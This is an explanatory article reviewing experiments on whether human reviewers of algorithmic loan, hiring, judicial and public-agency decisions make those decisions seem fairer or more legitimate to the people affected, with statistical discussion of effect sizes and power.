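# Human review and the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions

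## What human review of an algorithmic decision is and how its legitimacy is measured

Human review of an algorithmic decision is any arrangement in which a person can confirm, change or reject an algorithm's output, before or after it takes effect. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use human review when software scores a loan application, ranks job candidates or estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of US personnel managers in which the share of organizations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

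Having a person review an algorithmic decision before it takes effect might protect the decision subject, the person about whom the organization decides, from a bad decision. It might also lead her to regard the decision as fair and rightful. These two effects need separate evidence, because a reviewer could reassure decision subjects without changing any outcomes, or correct many errors that they never hear about.

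### One loan application, five procedures

Suppose Maya asks a bank for $12,000 to replace the van she uses for work. The bank has software that turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a score and recommends approval or refusal. The bank could handle her application in five ways.

| Procedure | What happens to the application | Where a person can change the result |
|---|---|---|
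| Officer alone | A loan officer reads the file and decides without a score | Throughout |
| Algorithm alone | The software scores the file and its recommendation takes effect | Nowhere |
| Studied score | An officer reads the file, forms a view, weighs it against the score and decides | Before the decision |
| Signed score | An officer sees the score and normally signs what it recommends, opening the file only now and then | Before the decision, at least in principle |
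| Appeal | The software's recommendation takes effect, and an officer reads the file if Maya objects | After a refusal |

An officer working alone has no algorithmic output to review, so only the last three procedures contain human review. In the studied-score and signed-score procedures, the officer is the final signer, the person whose approval turns a recommendation into a decision. Both are also hybrid procedures. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for procedures in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final authority.

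The two officers differ in how they use their discretion, meaning a reviewer's authority and practical ability to decide otherwise than the software recommends. An officer may have written permission to depart from the score but little practical ability to do so, with forty files to clear in an hour, no access to the payment history and a manager who queries every departure. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information, authority or will to change outcomes. It often involves rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining them. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", the use of nominal involvement to make an automated process look acceptable.

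Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested almost exactly this contrast in an experiment about public officials. In one of their scenarios, a senior police officer decides whether to order bodily searches in part of a city, with the help of a computer's estimate of the risk of assaults. In one version, the officer analyses every case independently, while in another the officer does so only sometimes and usually relies on the computer. Both versions state in the same words that the officer has discretion.

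The most obvious number to ask a bank for is the override rate, the share of an algorithm's recommendations that reviewers change or reject. If officers receive 1,000 recommendations and change 30, the rate is 3%. That rate might come from careful officers working with a good model or careless officers working with a bad one. Telling these apart requires knowing how many of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and whether those were the ones the officers changed. When officers review only appeals, the rate also depends on which cases are counted. If the software refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, 20 of them appeal, and the officer reverses 10 refusals, the officer has overturned half of the appealed refusals but 1% of the software's decisions.

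### Necessary steps and possible corrections

People in the field often describe a reviewer as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define involvement causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. Involvement is constitutive when the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective when the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

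Scales that rank automation by degree obscure the difference between software that needs a person's approval to act and software that acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. One influential scale places the second a single step above the first, but if the person is absent, only the second will act.

On this test, the officer who studies Maya's score and the officer who merely signs it have the same causal role. Each is a gate, because Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as constitutive however routine it has become. The appeal officer is a switch, because the refusal stands unless Maya objects. Appeals fit less well into the rest of their scheme, which distinguishes monitors who can step in before a particular output takes effect from monitors who inspect the logs later and adjust the system for future cases. An appeal officer changes a particular decision after it has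 taken effect. One could also treat the appeal as a separate decision process in which the officer is a gate. Baum and Laux allow for that kind of redescription. For example, a driver may be a gate for a car's lane changes and a switch for its choice of route.

A person's place in the causal chain therefore does not determine how much protection they provide. Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only when someone is prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them is part of the process but does not oversee the system. This distinction matters legally in Europe, where one statute restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and another requires effective oversight.

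They add a test of independence, which is whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgment without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score against legal reasoning and impressions of the defendant would pass this test. A clinician whose whole sense of which patients are in danger comes from long use of one alarm system might not, even when overriding it. The loan officer who reads the file before the score is closer to the judge.

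### Legitimacy, fairness, trust and acceptance

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is rightful and deserves acceptance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes this sociological sense from the political theorist David Beetham and treats legitimacy as a matter of recognition by those subject to power. Normative legitimacy means that the decision-maker actually has the right to decide and does so in a way that people ought to accept, which surveys of people's beliefs cannot establish. Maya might regard a refusal as rightful even though the software misread her income, or reject one that was lawful, accurate and well reasoned. Good performance does not guarantee recognition either. Abiri cites social media companies, which gave far more people the means to speak and organize but still faced a crisis of legitimacy as users asked why a handful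 of firms should set the rules.

Fairness also has two senses. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal fairness, a mathematical property of an algorithm's outputs, from fairness as people judge it. Demographic parity, for instance, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each social group. Equalized odds requires the software to make each kind of error at the same rate in each group. Maya could still feel wronged even if the bank satisfied either criterion. Her judgment might concern the outcome (distributive fairness), the way the bank reached it (procedural fairness), or the explanation and respect she received (interactional fairness). Research on human review mostly measures how fair people judge the procedure to be, apart from the outcome.

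Trust and acceptance are related to fairness but distinct from it. In the framework of Lindermayr and colleagues, which is still at an early theoretical stage, trust in an institution shapes the fairness judgment, the judgment contributes to acceptance, and acceptance may in turn change the judgment. These links don't always hold. Maya may trust a bank that has served her for years and still think this refusal unfair. She may also accept the refusal because she will need the same bank next spring. A high fairness rating is therefore evidence about legitimacy only if some theory connects the two.

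### The procedural justice account

Most researchers rely on a theory that comes largely from the American psychologist Tom Tyler and his collaborators. They argue that people judge authorities by how they decide as well as by what they decide. People look for neutrality, voice (a chance to put their side), respectful treatment, and a serious effort to get the facts right. Maya would have voice if she could explain that her one missed payment fell in the week of an operation.

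Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review why voice should matter. Voice gives the speaker a chance to influence the result, and it acknowledges her as a member of the community whose view deserves a hearing. Voice can therefore raise fairness judgments even when it comes too late to change the result, but only if people feel that someone heard them and that the exercise was not a sham.

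An algorithm could strengthen or weaken these features. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that people may see software as neutral and free of personal bias, or as discriminatory, and that someone whose case a program handles as a data point may not feel treated with dignity. Fair procedures increase perceived legitimacy partly because people believe they produce more accurate outcomes, so a preference for a human officer may partly reflect a guess that the officer would make fewer mistakes.

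That guess is central to an old disagreement about why people care about procedure. On an instrumental account, they value a procedure because it gives them control over the outcome, including the chance to reverse errors. On a relational account, they value it for what it shows about their standing. Wang and colleagues derive a testable difference between the two accounts. If applicants want a reviewer to catch mistakes, they should value the reviewer more as the software errs more often. If they care about standing, they should still place some value on a reviewer even when the system is very accurate.

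What people believe about a decision matters to courts and agencies because they depend on voluntary compliance. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and that litigants who think they had a fair procedure are more willing to recognize a tribunal's authority and accept its ruling. The argument applies only loosely to a bank, since Maya doesn't have to obey it and can complain, sue or borrow elsewhere. In hiring, about two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help choose whom to hire. These findings don't show that the beliefs are correct, and psychologists who study procedural justice describe how people experience fairness without judging whether they are right.

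### How experiments turn perceptions into numbers

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read and rate different versions of a case. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues gave a story about a man named John Smith to 1,710 people, a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, race and politics. John wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and was refused each time. A human made the decision in half of the versions and an algorithm in the other half. The versions also differed in whether John had a hearing and whether an outsider could trace the reasoning, which made 24 versions in total.

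Participants then completed a short questionnaire. In the central item, they rated how far they agreed that the decision-maker's procedure for arriving at the decision was fair, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). In separate items, they judged whether the decision-maker had considered all relevant facts, understood John's perspective and given him a good opportunity to speak. They also estimated how often such a decision-maker would be correct, from 0 to 100.

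Each participant read one version only, a design that researchers call between-subjects. Someone who reads about a human judge and then about a robot judge can see what the experiment is for, and may rate the contrast instead of the case. With one version each, and chance deciding who reads which, the groups should be alike on average in everything but the text. A difference in their mean ratings is then an effect of the text, give or take sampling error. The human-AI fairness gap is that difference:

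gap = mean rating of the human procedure − mean rating of the otherwise similar automated procedure

Chen and colleagues found a gap of 0.466 points on a scale that spans six points, or a little under 8% of its length. Their standard error of 0.097 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.66. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 US participants to rate procedures from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair"). The mean rating was 4.89 for human officials and 4.64 for the automated procedure, a gap of 0.25. Both means are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants on average rated even the automated procedure as more fair than unfair.

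The same arithmetic extends to hybrid procedures. If the means were, to use invented figures, 5.0 for a human, 4.5 for an algorithm and 4.9 for an officer who sees a score, the hybrid procedure would close 0.4 points of the 0.5-point gap, or 80%. Such percentages are unstable when the gap itself is small. Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" is also risky. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculate that, with about 400 people in each group and a lenient 10% significance level, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.27 points. That is slightly more than the whole gap they observed, which they could establish because each participant rated three cases. A smaller study could easily report that a reviewer had closed the gap when there were too few participants to detect the remaining difference.

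In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between options or rate them while several features vary at random, and researchers use the responses to estimate how much each feature matters. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked each time which system they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied in six features: who decides, what share of qualified applicants is wrongly rejected, and whether there is an explanation, a human option from the start, human re-review after rejection, or an independent bias audit. In one pair, System A let the AI decide alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. System B had the AI suggest and a human decide, gave a meaningful explanation, and wrongly rejected about 30%. The systems were otherwise the same.

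Researchers cannot tell from one such choice which feature drove it, but they can separate the features' effects over some 15,000 choices because the features vary randomly. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of choosing a system when one level of a feature replaces another, across all the other features. For example, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised that probability by 28.5 percentage points. The estimate combines how many people care with how much they care, so it does not measure the share of people who prefer a change and can even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference.

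The strength of this design is that it states the error rate. When a vignette omits accuracy, readers may supply their own assumptions about human error, which then affect how they rate the human official. Chen and colleagues addressed this by describing both the judge and the algorithm as very accurate, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants for their own estimates. However, a forced choice shows only which of two systems an applicant prefers, not whether the applicant regards either as legitimate.

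### From a rating to people's lives

Random assignment allows these experiments to provide strong evidence that one description produced higher ratings than another among people like the participants. How widely that result applies depends first on who took part. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Of their sample, 63% were men, and most had a four-year college degree or more.

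Perceived legitimacy also depends on whether the decision affects the participant. Someone reading about John Smith loses nothing when he goes to prison, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the targets of a decision react differently from observers. Their own respondents were looking for work and answered as applicants, although no employer was rejecting them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want a procedure if it affected them personally and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers hardly differed. That is mildly reassuring, but imagining a refusal is a weak substitute for receiving one. Their participants did not know how any case had turned out, whereas Maya would judge the procedure knowing she had been refused.

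The largest difference may be in what people know. An experimenter can tell participants that the officer usually follows the algorithm, and they can take that into account. Maya's letter has an officer's name at the bottom and would look the same whether the officer spent half an hour or two seconds on her file. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesize that people judge fairness mainly against their own, often incomplete, picture of how a system works, and sometimes by superficial cues. An officer's signature could be such a cue. The bank cannot learn from fairness ratings whether its officers catch wrong refusals. To find out, it would have to compare the files, the recommendations and the final decisions.

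## Experiments that add a human final decision-maker

Several research teams have tested whether people think better of an automated procedure when a person makes the final decision. In the simplest design, some participants read about software that decides alone, and others read about software whose output goes to a person for the final decision. Some teams add a third version, in which people decide with little or no help from software, to measure how much fairer, if at all, participants consider human decisions than automated ones.

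### The evidence in 2021

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies selected from more than 2,500 publications. Eleven of the studies covered criminal justice and seven covered work. Researchers collected almost all of the data in Western democracies, with 23 of the studies conducted in the United States. They also measured different things under the name of fairness. Most looked at outcomes, and some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of which personal data go into the model.

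In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) summarize the review as finding no clear public preference between purely human and hybrid procedures. They add that few experiments had compared hybrid procedures with both purely human and purely algorithmic ones in more than one setting, and that researchers had often relied on paid volunteers from online marketplaces.

### Studies that found a benefit

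Kern and colleagues tried to make that comparison. In July 2021 they surveyed the German Internet Panel, whose organizers recruit members at random from the general population and gave computers to early recruits who lacked one. The 3,930 respondents each read up to four short descriptions, one each about a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency.

The versions differed in who decided. In the automated version for the employment agency, a program compares a job seeker with people who have completed a training or support measure and automatically decides whether she receives one. In the hybrid version, the program makes the same comparison but only gives an employee a recommendation. The description ends with the sentence, "The final decision is made by the employee." In the third version, the program only supplies information, and the employee makes the comparison and decides.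 After each description, respondents rated how fair this way of deciding was on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

On average, respondents rated the hybrid procedure about as fair as the mainly human one, and both as fairer than full automation. Removing the human lowered ratings most in the employment and prison scenarios. In the bank scenarios, respondents rated the hybrid procedure above the mainly human one. Across all versions, however, they chose the two lower answers more often than the two higher ones, so many people still thought the procedures unfair even when a human made the final decision.

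The size of this benefit is harder to state because the statistical model treats the four answers as bands on a continuous scale, so its estimates aren't comparable with gaps in rating points. The experiment collected 15,525 ratings, about 5,000 for each type of decider, so it could detect very small differences. The direction of the result is therefore secure, but its statistical significance doesn't mean the effect is large. Even the mainly human version, which served as the benchmark, included a computer program, so the experiment didn't compare the hybrid procedure with an employee who works from a paper file.

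Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked 294 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk directly about the legitimacy of public decisions made by a computer program. Each worker read 30 short descriptions of decisions about which potholes to repair, which schools to fund, which neighborhoods to patrol, which health services a patient receives and which prisoners to release early. Every description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. Participants used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". In a separate survey, 305 workers judged the same kinds of decisions made by a group of people.

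The descriptions of the program ended in one of three ways, and the human version had no such ending.

| Who decides, and what the organization does | Mean legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Program; the organization neither notifies citizens nor provides oversight | −26.39 |
| Program; the organization notifies citizens that a program decides | −3.86 |
| Program; the organization hires a professional to oversee the decision | 8.94 |
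| A group of people | −8.72 |

In a regression that accounts for the other features of the descriptions, participants rated the program's legitimacy 11 points higher with oversight than with notification, and 34 points higher than with neither (17% of the slider's length). Ratings fell by about 11 points for every additional ten percentage points of error. Compared with having neither oversight nor notification, adding an overseer therefore raised perceived legitimacy about as much as cutting the error rate by 30 percentage points, although no overseer was described as catching a mistake. Participants may have assumed that an overseer would reduce future errors, but the stated error rate was the same with and without one.

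The 34-point figure probably overstates the benefit of adding an overseer. The lowest-rated version explicitly describes an organization that neither informs citizens nor monitors anything, so almost any safeguard would look good by comparison. It is better to compare the overseer version with the notification version, because the organization has taken some action in both.

Surprisingly, an overseen program also scored almost 18 points higher than human decision-makers. Much of this lead seems to come from unflattering details in the descriptions. Participants marked people down more than programs for making errors and for using general data about citizens' online behavior. If the effects in the regression simply add up, the human group would score about 32 and the overseen program about 35 at a 10% error rate and with data collected for the purpose. That is close to the rough equality Kern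 and colleagues found.

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, ran two survey experiments with 109 Dutch public employees to test how using algorithms for such decisions affects procedural justice as employees see it. She expected the effect to depend on the complexity of the task. According to Kern and colleagues' account of her results, employees judged human decision-makers to be procedurally fairer for highly complex tasks, and adding an algorithm to a human decision-maker could increase perceived justice. The second result is about adding an algorithm to a manager's decision, whereas most of the debate about human review is about adding a person to an algorithm's decision. It suggests that employees don't see the algorithm simply as a source of unfairness that a human must offset. With only 109 participants, though, the estimates cannot be very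 precise.

In the most recent of these experiments, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people online to evaluate a legal decision and varied what they disclosed about its source. Participants rated decisions by an AI judge as significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how the judge treated the parties. They rated hybrid decisions much like human ones. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 88 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations between two groups. The study could therefore have missed a smaller but still noticeable gap between hybrid and human judges.

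### Studies that found no effect

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented Mechanical Turk workers with a decision about themselves. They described an algorithm for awarding the platform's "Masters" qualification, which gives access to exclusive and usually better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an identification number, and the researchers then told them that the algorithm had checked their work history and passed or failed them. The researchers had actually assigned the results at random, which they revealed at the end.

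In half of the versions of the description, the algorithm made the final decision. In the other half, its decision "is then considered on a case-by-case basis by MTurk staff". Participants had to pass a quiz on the description to continue, so careless reading probably does not explain the results. The 579 people in the analysis answered six questions about the fairness and quality of the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding staff had no detectable effect on the average rating, which was 0.09 points higher (standard error 0.113). Being told that they had failed lowered participants' ratings by 1.04 points, and seeing that the algorithm made more errors for some demographic groups than for others lowered them by 0.40.

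Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever test gives the most interesting result. They told 267 people on Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants, about Kim, whose bank had refused an online loan application. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the process, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

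In the version with oversight, an AI system evaluates every application. The bank emails the verdict if the system is highly confident, but if its confidence is low, a human oversees the decision and gives the final verdict. Participants rated procedural fairness using seven statements on matters such as consistency, bias and the chance to correct a mistake.

Oversight made almost no difference to the average of the seven ratings (p = 0.95). The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 7.4 times as likely under the hypothesis that oversight had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis. Explanations strongly improved ratings of the information Kim received, and the chance to contest the result strongly improved ratings of the procedure, so the experiment could detect at least large effects.

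The 2021 review left open whether people prefer purely human or hybrid procedures. Together with the positive studies, these results suggest that people often rate the two about equally. Evidence from a random national sample also suggests that people rate procedures with a human decider more highly than full automation, though it is still unclear under what conditions they do. The research still covers a narrow range of places, as participants in the later experiments came from Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and other rich countries.

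### Whether chance explains the disagreement

A null result from a small experiment and a positive result from a large one may reflect the same modest effect. Yurrita and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, and they used a strict significance threshold of 0.0045 because they were testing eleven hypotheses. If oversight raised ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, their experiment would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of finding a significant effect. The Bayes factor doesn't solve this problem, because it compares "no effect" with an alternative that includes large effects as well as small ones, so a very small effect can produce much the same result as no effect.

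The experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It had about a 75% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval, about −0.13 to 0.31 points, includes a benefit of 0.25 points, the whole human-AI gap in the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, but not one of 0.47, the gap that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in their story about John Smith.

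These figures can be compared only roughly with the legitimacy ratings of Waldman and Martin, since a slider and a seven-point scale may not be equivalent. The upper end of the interval is about 5% of the scale's length, while adding an overseer in Waldman and Martin raised ratings by 17% over no governance, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. But the overseer raised ratings by only 5.5% over notification, which is close to the top of the interval. Notification is the closer match because participants in both null studies knew that software was involved. Low power therefore explains some of the disagreement, but the choice of baseline explains more.

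### What participants compared and what they knew

The designs also differ in ways that would make a human reviewer more or less noticeable.

| Study | Descriptions per participant | Cases a person handles | Human benchmark | Effect of adding the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Up to four, in different settings | All | Mainly human version | Fairer |
| Waldman and Martin | Thirty | Not stated | Separate survey | More legitimate |
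| Wang, Harper and Zhu | One | All, after the algorithm's decision | None | None detected |
| Yurrita and colleagues | One | Those in which the software has low confidence | None | None detected |

Both teams that found a clear benefit over full automation showed each participant several descriptions. Someone who reads 30 nearly identical texts soon notices that the last sentence changes, but a participant who reads only one text about Kim can't make that comparison. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their design may have diluted the effect of oversight for this reason. The single-description experiments are closer to the position of a real applicant, who usually meets one procedure at a time, as Maya does at her bank, while the repeated ones are closer to that of a citizen who compares policies.

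This can't be the full explanation if participants in the experiment by Demir and colleagues each judged a single decision, as their summary suggests, because participants still distinguished between an AI judge and a hybrid one.

Neither study that found a null result included a condition in which a human decided alone. This omission makes the results ambiguous, although it does not by itself lower ratings of the hybrid procedure. Participants may have wanted a human to decide on Kim's loan and found this reviewer inadequate, or they might have rated a loan officer no higher than the software, leaving no gap in ratings for the reviewer to close.

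The human's role also differs between the descriptions. In the German experiment, the software recommends and the employee decides. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the algorithm has already made a "decision" and staff consider it. That wording does not establish that they can or will reverse it. At Kim's bank, most applicants may never reach a human, and participants could not tell whether Kim did. In Baum and Laux's terms, the German employee is clearly a gate, but Kim's refusal may not have passed through any gate.

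Yurrita and colleagues similarly suggest that people may sort decision-makers into "human" and "not human", and that a procedure in which software makes the first prediction could still count as not human. In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Thirteen wanted a human to make the final decision in every case.

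The wording explains the null results well but the positive ones less well. Of the four experiments, Waldman and Martin's gives the overseer the vaguest job. The list of experimental conditions calls this person a "privacy professional", whose expertise would have little relevance to parole or potholes, and doesn't say that they can change a decision. Participants still responded favorably to the oversight. These four experiments cannot separate the effect of a reviewer's presence from the effect of the reviewer's work. Experiments can do so by varying only the depth of review.

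### Domain, stakes and bad news

Both null results come from tasks that a bank or platform could plausibly standardize. Loan software weighs income and credit history, and the qualification algorithm checks a record of past work. The positive studies also found only small benefits for such tasks. In Waldman and Martin's study of five public decisions, oversight scored 19 points higher than notification for parole and 17 points higher for police patrols, but only a statistically insignificant 2 points higher for potholes. Kern and colleagues suggest that people see banking and unemployment decisions as easier to standardize than hiring and prison release, which agrees with Nagtegaal's finding about complex tasks.

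The German respondents rated full automation below the mainly human procedure even at the bank, so the banking setting alone does not explain the null result in the loan study.

Waldman and Martin predicted that human oversight would add less legitimacy as decisions became more important, but their results contradicted this. These results do not establish that people want a human because the stakes are high, since the study varied importance by changing the task. Parole matters more than pothole repair, but it also seems to need more judgment and concerns a particular person.

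Yurrita and colleagues varied the stakes of a loan decision while keeping the task the same. Participants considered a home loan more important than a holiday loan, but human oversight made no more difference for one than for the other. The data were about seven times as likely under a model without this interaction between stakes and oversight as under a model with it. The result favors the view that the kind of judgment a task requires matters more than the stakes, although participants did not consider even the holiday loan trivial. An experiment that varied the kind of judgment and the stakes independently would be a better test.

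The outcome of the case may matter too. The bank in Kim's study always refused the loan. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments in which people judged AI to be fairer than a human when a decision went against them, because they saw the AI as unemotional. If so, involving a human in an unfavorable decision could make people suspicious as well as reassure them, and the two effects might cancel out.

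The Mechanical Turk experiment at most weakly suggests the same pattern. The effect of adding staff was 0.42 points lower among workers who learned that they had failed than among those who had passed, but the confidence interval, from about −0.85 to 0.01, just includes zero. The John Smith story is evidence against the pattern. Its human judges received higher fairness ratings than the algorithm even though he lost every time, perhaps because the story left little reason to doubt the judges' accuracy. Bad news remains only a plausible contributor until someone varies both the outcome and the reviewer in a large enough sample.

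### Which part of fairness a reviewer affects

An average fairness score could also hide a real effect if a reviewer improves one aspect of a procedure and worsens another. Yurrita and colleagues checked for this by analysing their seven statements separately. Oversight did not raise ratings on any of them, and it slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and free from bias the process was.

This analysis was unplanned and used the ordinary 5% threshold for each of the seven statements. If the answers were independent and oversight had no effect, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. The two differences are therefore tentative and worth testing in further research.

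The participants' comments give a reason to investigate this further. Thirty-nine of them thought that algorithms help remove human bias, and 44 discussed the advantages and drawbacks of treating everyone by the same standard. One wrote that the process was fair "because it can't be biased because it's AI". AI can be biased, but someone who believes it can't would see a human reviewer as a possible source of prejudice.

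The lower consistency rating may have been accurate. Under the bank's rule, one applicant's file goes to a human because the software's confidence is low, while another applicant is refused automatically, so the two go through different procedures. A bank that sent every file to an officer would avoid this inconsistency, though its officers might still disagree with one another.

The other experiments used measures that would weight such effects differently. Wang, Harper and Zhu asked about fairness to applicants, fairness to the organization, and whether the process would make mistakes. A worker could think the staff's involvement made the process fairer to applicants but more prone to mistakes. Demir and colleagues included interactional fairness, on which the AI judge scored poorly. Yurrita and colleagues measured the quality of the information Kim received and the fairness of the procedure,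 but did not ask whether the bank had treated Kim with respect. A reviewer might have made the treatment seem more respectful even while making the process look less consistent. The single question in the German survey would have captured only the net effect.

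## Experiments that vary how much the reviewer does

If people value real review, they should rate an officer who studies every file before making the final decision higher than one who rarely opens any. If a human presence is enough to reassure them, they should rate the two officers about the same.

### Police searches, school places and refugees

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared four procedures, with about 400 participants reading about each. Each participant read about just one procedure, in three settings. Besides the police searches, the settings were school admissions, where a board estimates applicants' chances of graduating, and refugee placement, where an immigration officer estimates where refugees are likely to find work.

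In the human procedure, the official analyses the case material in depth and decides without an algorithm. In the machine procedure, the algorithm analyses the material and makes a decision the official cannot override. In both hybrid procedures, an official sees the algorithm's estimate and has the final say. With high involvement, "The decision will never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the official also analyses every case. With low involvement, "The decision will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the official analyses only some cases.

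Besides fairness, participants rated the accuracy of the estimate behind the decision, also from 1 to 7.

| Procedure | Fairness, all settings | Police | School | Refugees | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Low involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

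Across the three settings, the official working alone scored 0.25 points above the machine. The low-involvement procedure scored 0.20 points above the machine, or 80% of that gap, and the high-involvement procedure scored 0.56 points above it, more than twice the gap.

The researchers used a rank test to check whether ratings tended to be higher in one group than in another. High involvement received higher ratings than each of the other procedures (p < .001), and low involvement received higher ratings than the machine (p = .031). Ratings for low involvement and the human procedure did not differ significantly (p = .168). The test treats each participant's three ratings as if they came from three people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. However, a regression that accounts for repeated ratings and adjusts for participants' backgrounds gives the same pattern, with higher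 ratings for high involvement than for low involvement (p < .001) and for low involvement than for the machine (p = .017).

The data are too imprecise to support Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's conclusion that people perceive low involvement and purely human decisions as equally fair. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55, as their power calculation assumes, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is between about 0.12 and 0.21 points, depending on how similar each participant's three ratings are. Low involvement scored 0.05 points below the human procedure, but the true shortfall could be zero or close to the whole 0.25-point gap, so the 80% figure is a rough estimate.

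### Differences between the settings

The 80% figure also averages three quite different results. For police searches, participants rated the officer working alone no higher than the machine, so there was no gap for a reviewer to close. For refugees, low involvement recovered 0.23 of a 0.29-point gap, though neither number is statistically significant at the 5% level. For school admissions, where participants most valued human decisions, low involvement recovered only 0.16 of a 0.45-point gap (about 36%) and scored significantly below the human board (p = .004).

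Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the low rating for police officers may reflect a loss of trust after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also point out that a board makes the school decision, while a single official decides in the other two settings. Participants may have liked having several people deliberate, which would explain some of the large gap for schools.

The difference between high and low involvement is much steadier and is significant in all three settings, at 0.28 points for the police, 0.43 for schools and 0.35 for refugees. Participants responded to the amount of human work even though each read about only one level of involvement. A single description can therefore make a reviewer's contribution noticeable if it states plainly what the reviewer does. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, where oversight had no detectable effect, participants read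 only that a human oversees the uncertain cases.

Unlike the machine procedure, the low-involvement procedure lets the official override the algorithm and has them occasionally analyse a case themselves. Either difference could have produced the 0.20-point increase. Separating their effects would require a version in which the official may override any decision but never analyses a case.

### Accuracy and the value of a second analysis

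Perceived accuracy helps explain why people preferred high involvement. Participants rated it more accurate than any other procedure, while their accuracy ratings for the human and the machine did not differ significantly. When the regression holds perceived accuracy constant, the fairness advantage of high involvement over the human procedure shrinks to borderline significance (p = .063), but the machine's disadvantage stays about the same size.

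Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by a third variable. Perceived accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the advantage of high involvement over the human procedure, but they found no significant evidence that it explained the machine's penalty. Participants seem to have liked the combination of two analyses partly because they expected it to be right more often, and to have disliked the machine for other reasons.

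Participants rated low involvement slightly more accurate than the human procedure but no fairer. With perceived accuracy held constant, its fairness rating is lower than that of the human procedure, though only at borderline significance (p = .067), and still clearly lower than that of high involvement. People may therefore object to low involvement for some reason besides the mistakes they expect. On the relational account of procedural justice, they could be objecting that nobody considered the particular person's case.

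This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. They asked participants about accuracy right after asking about fairness, so someone who liked a procedure in general might have rated it highly on both. An experiment that told participants each procedure's error rate would avoid this problem.

High involvement also saves the agency no labor, because the official repeats the algorithm's entire analysis in every case. The ratings do not reflect this drawback. Low involvement does save labor, which makes it tempting for an agency to settle for a rating close to that of its present officials.

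### Judges who review briefly

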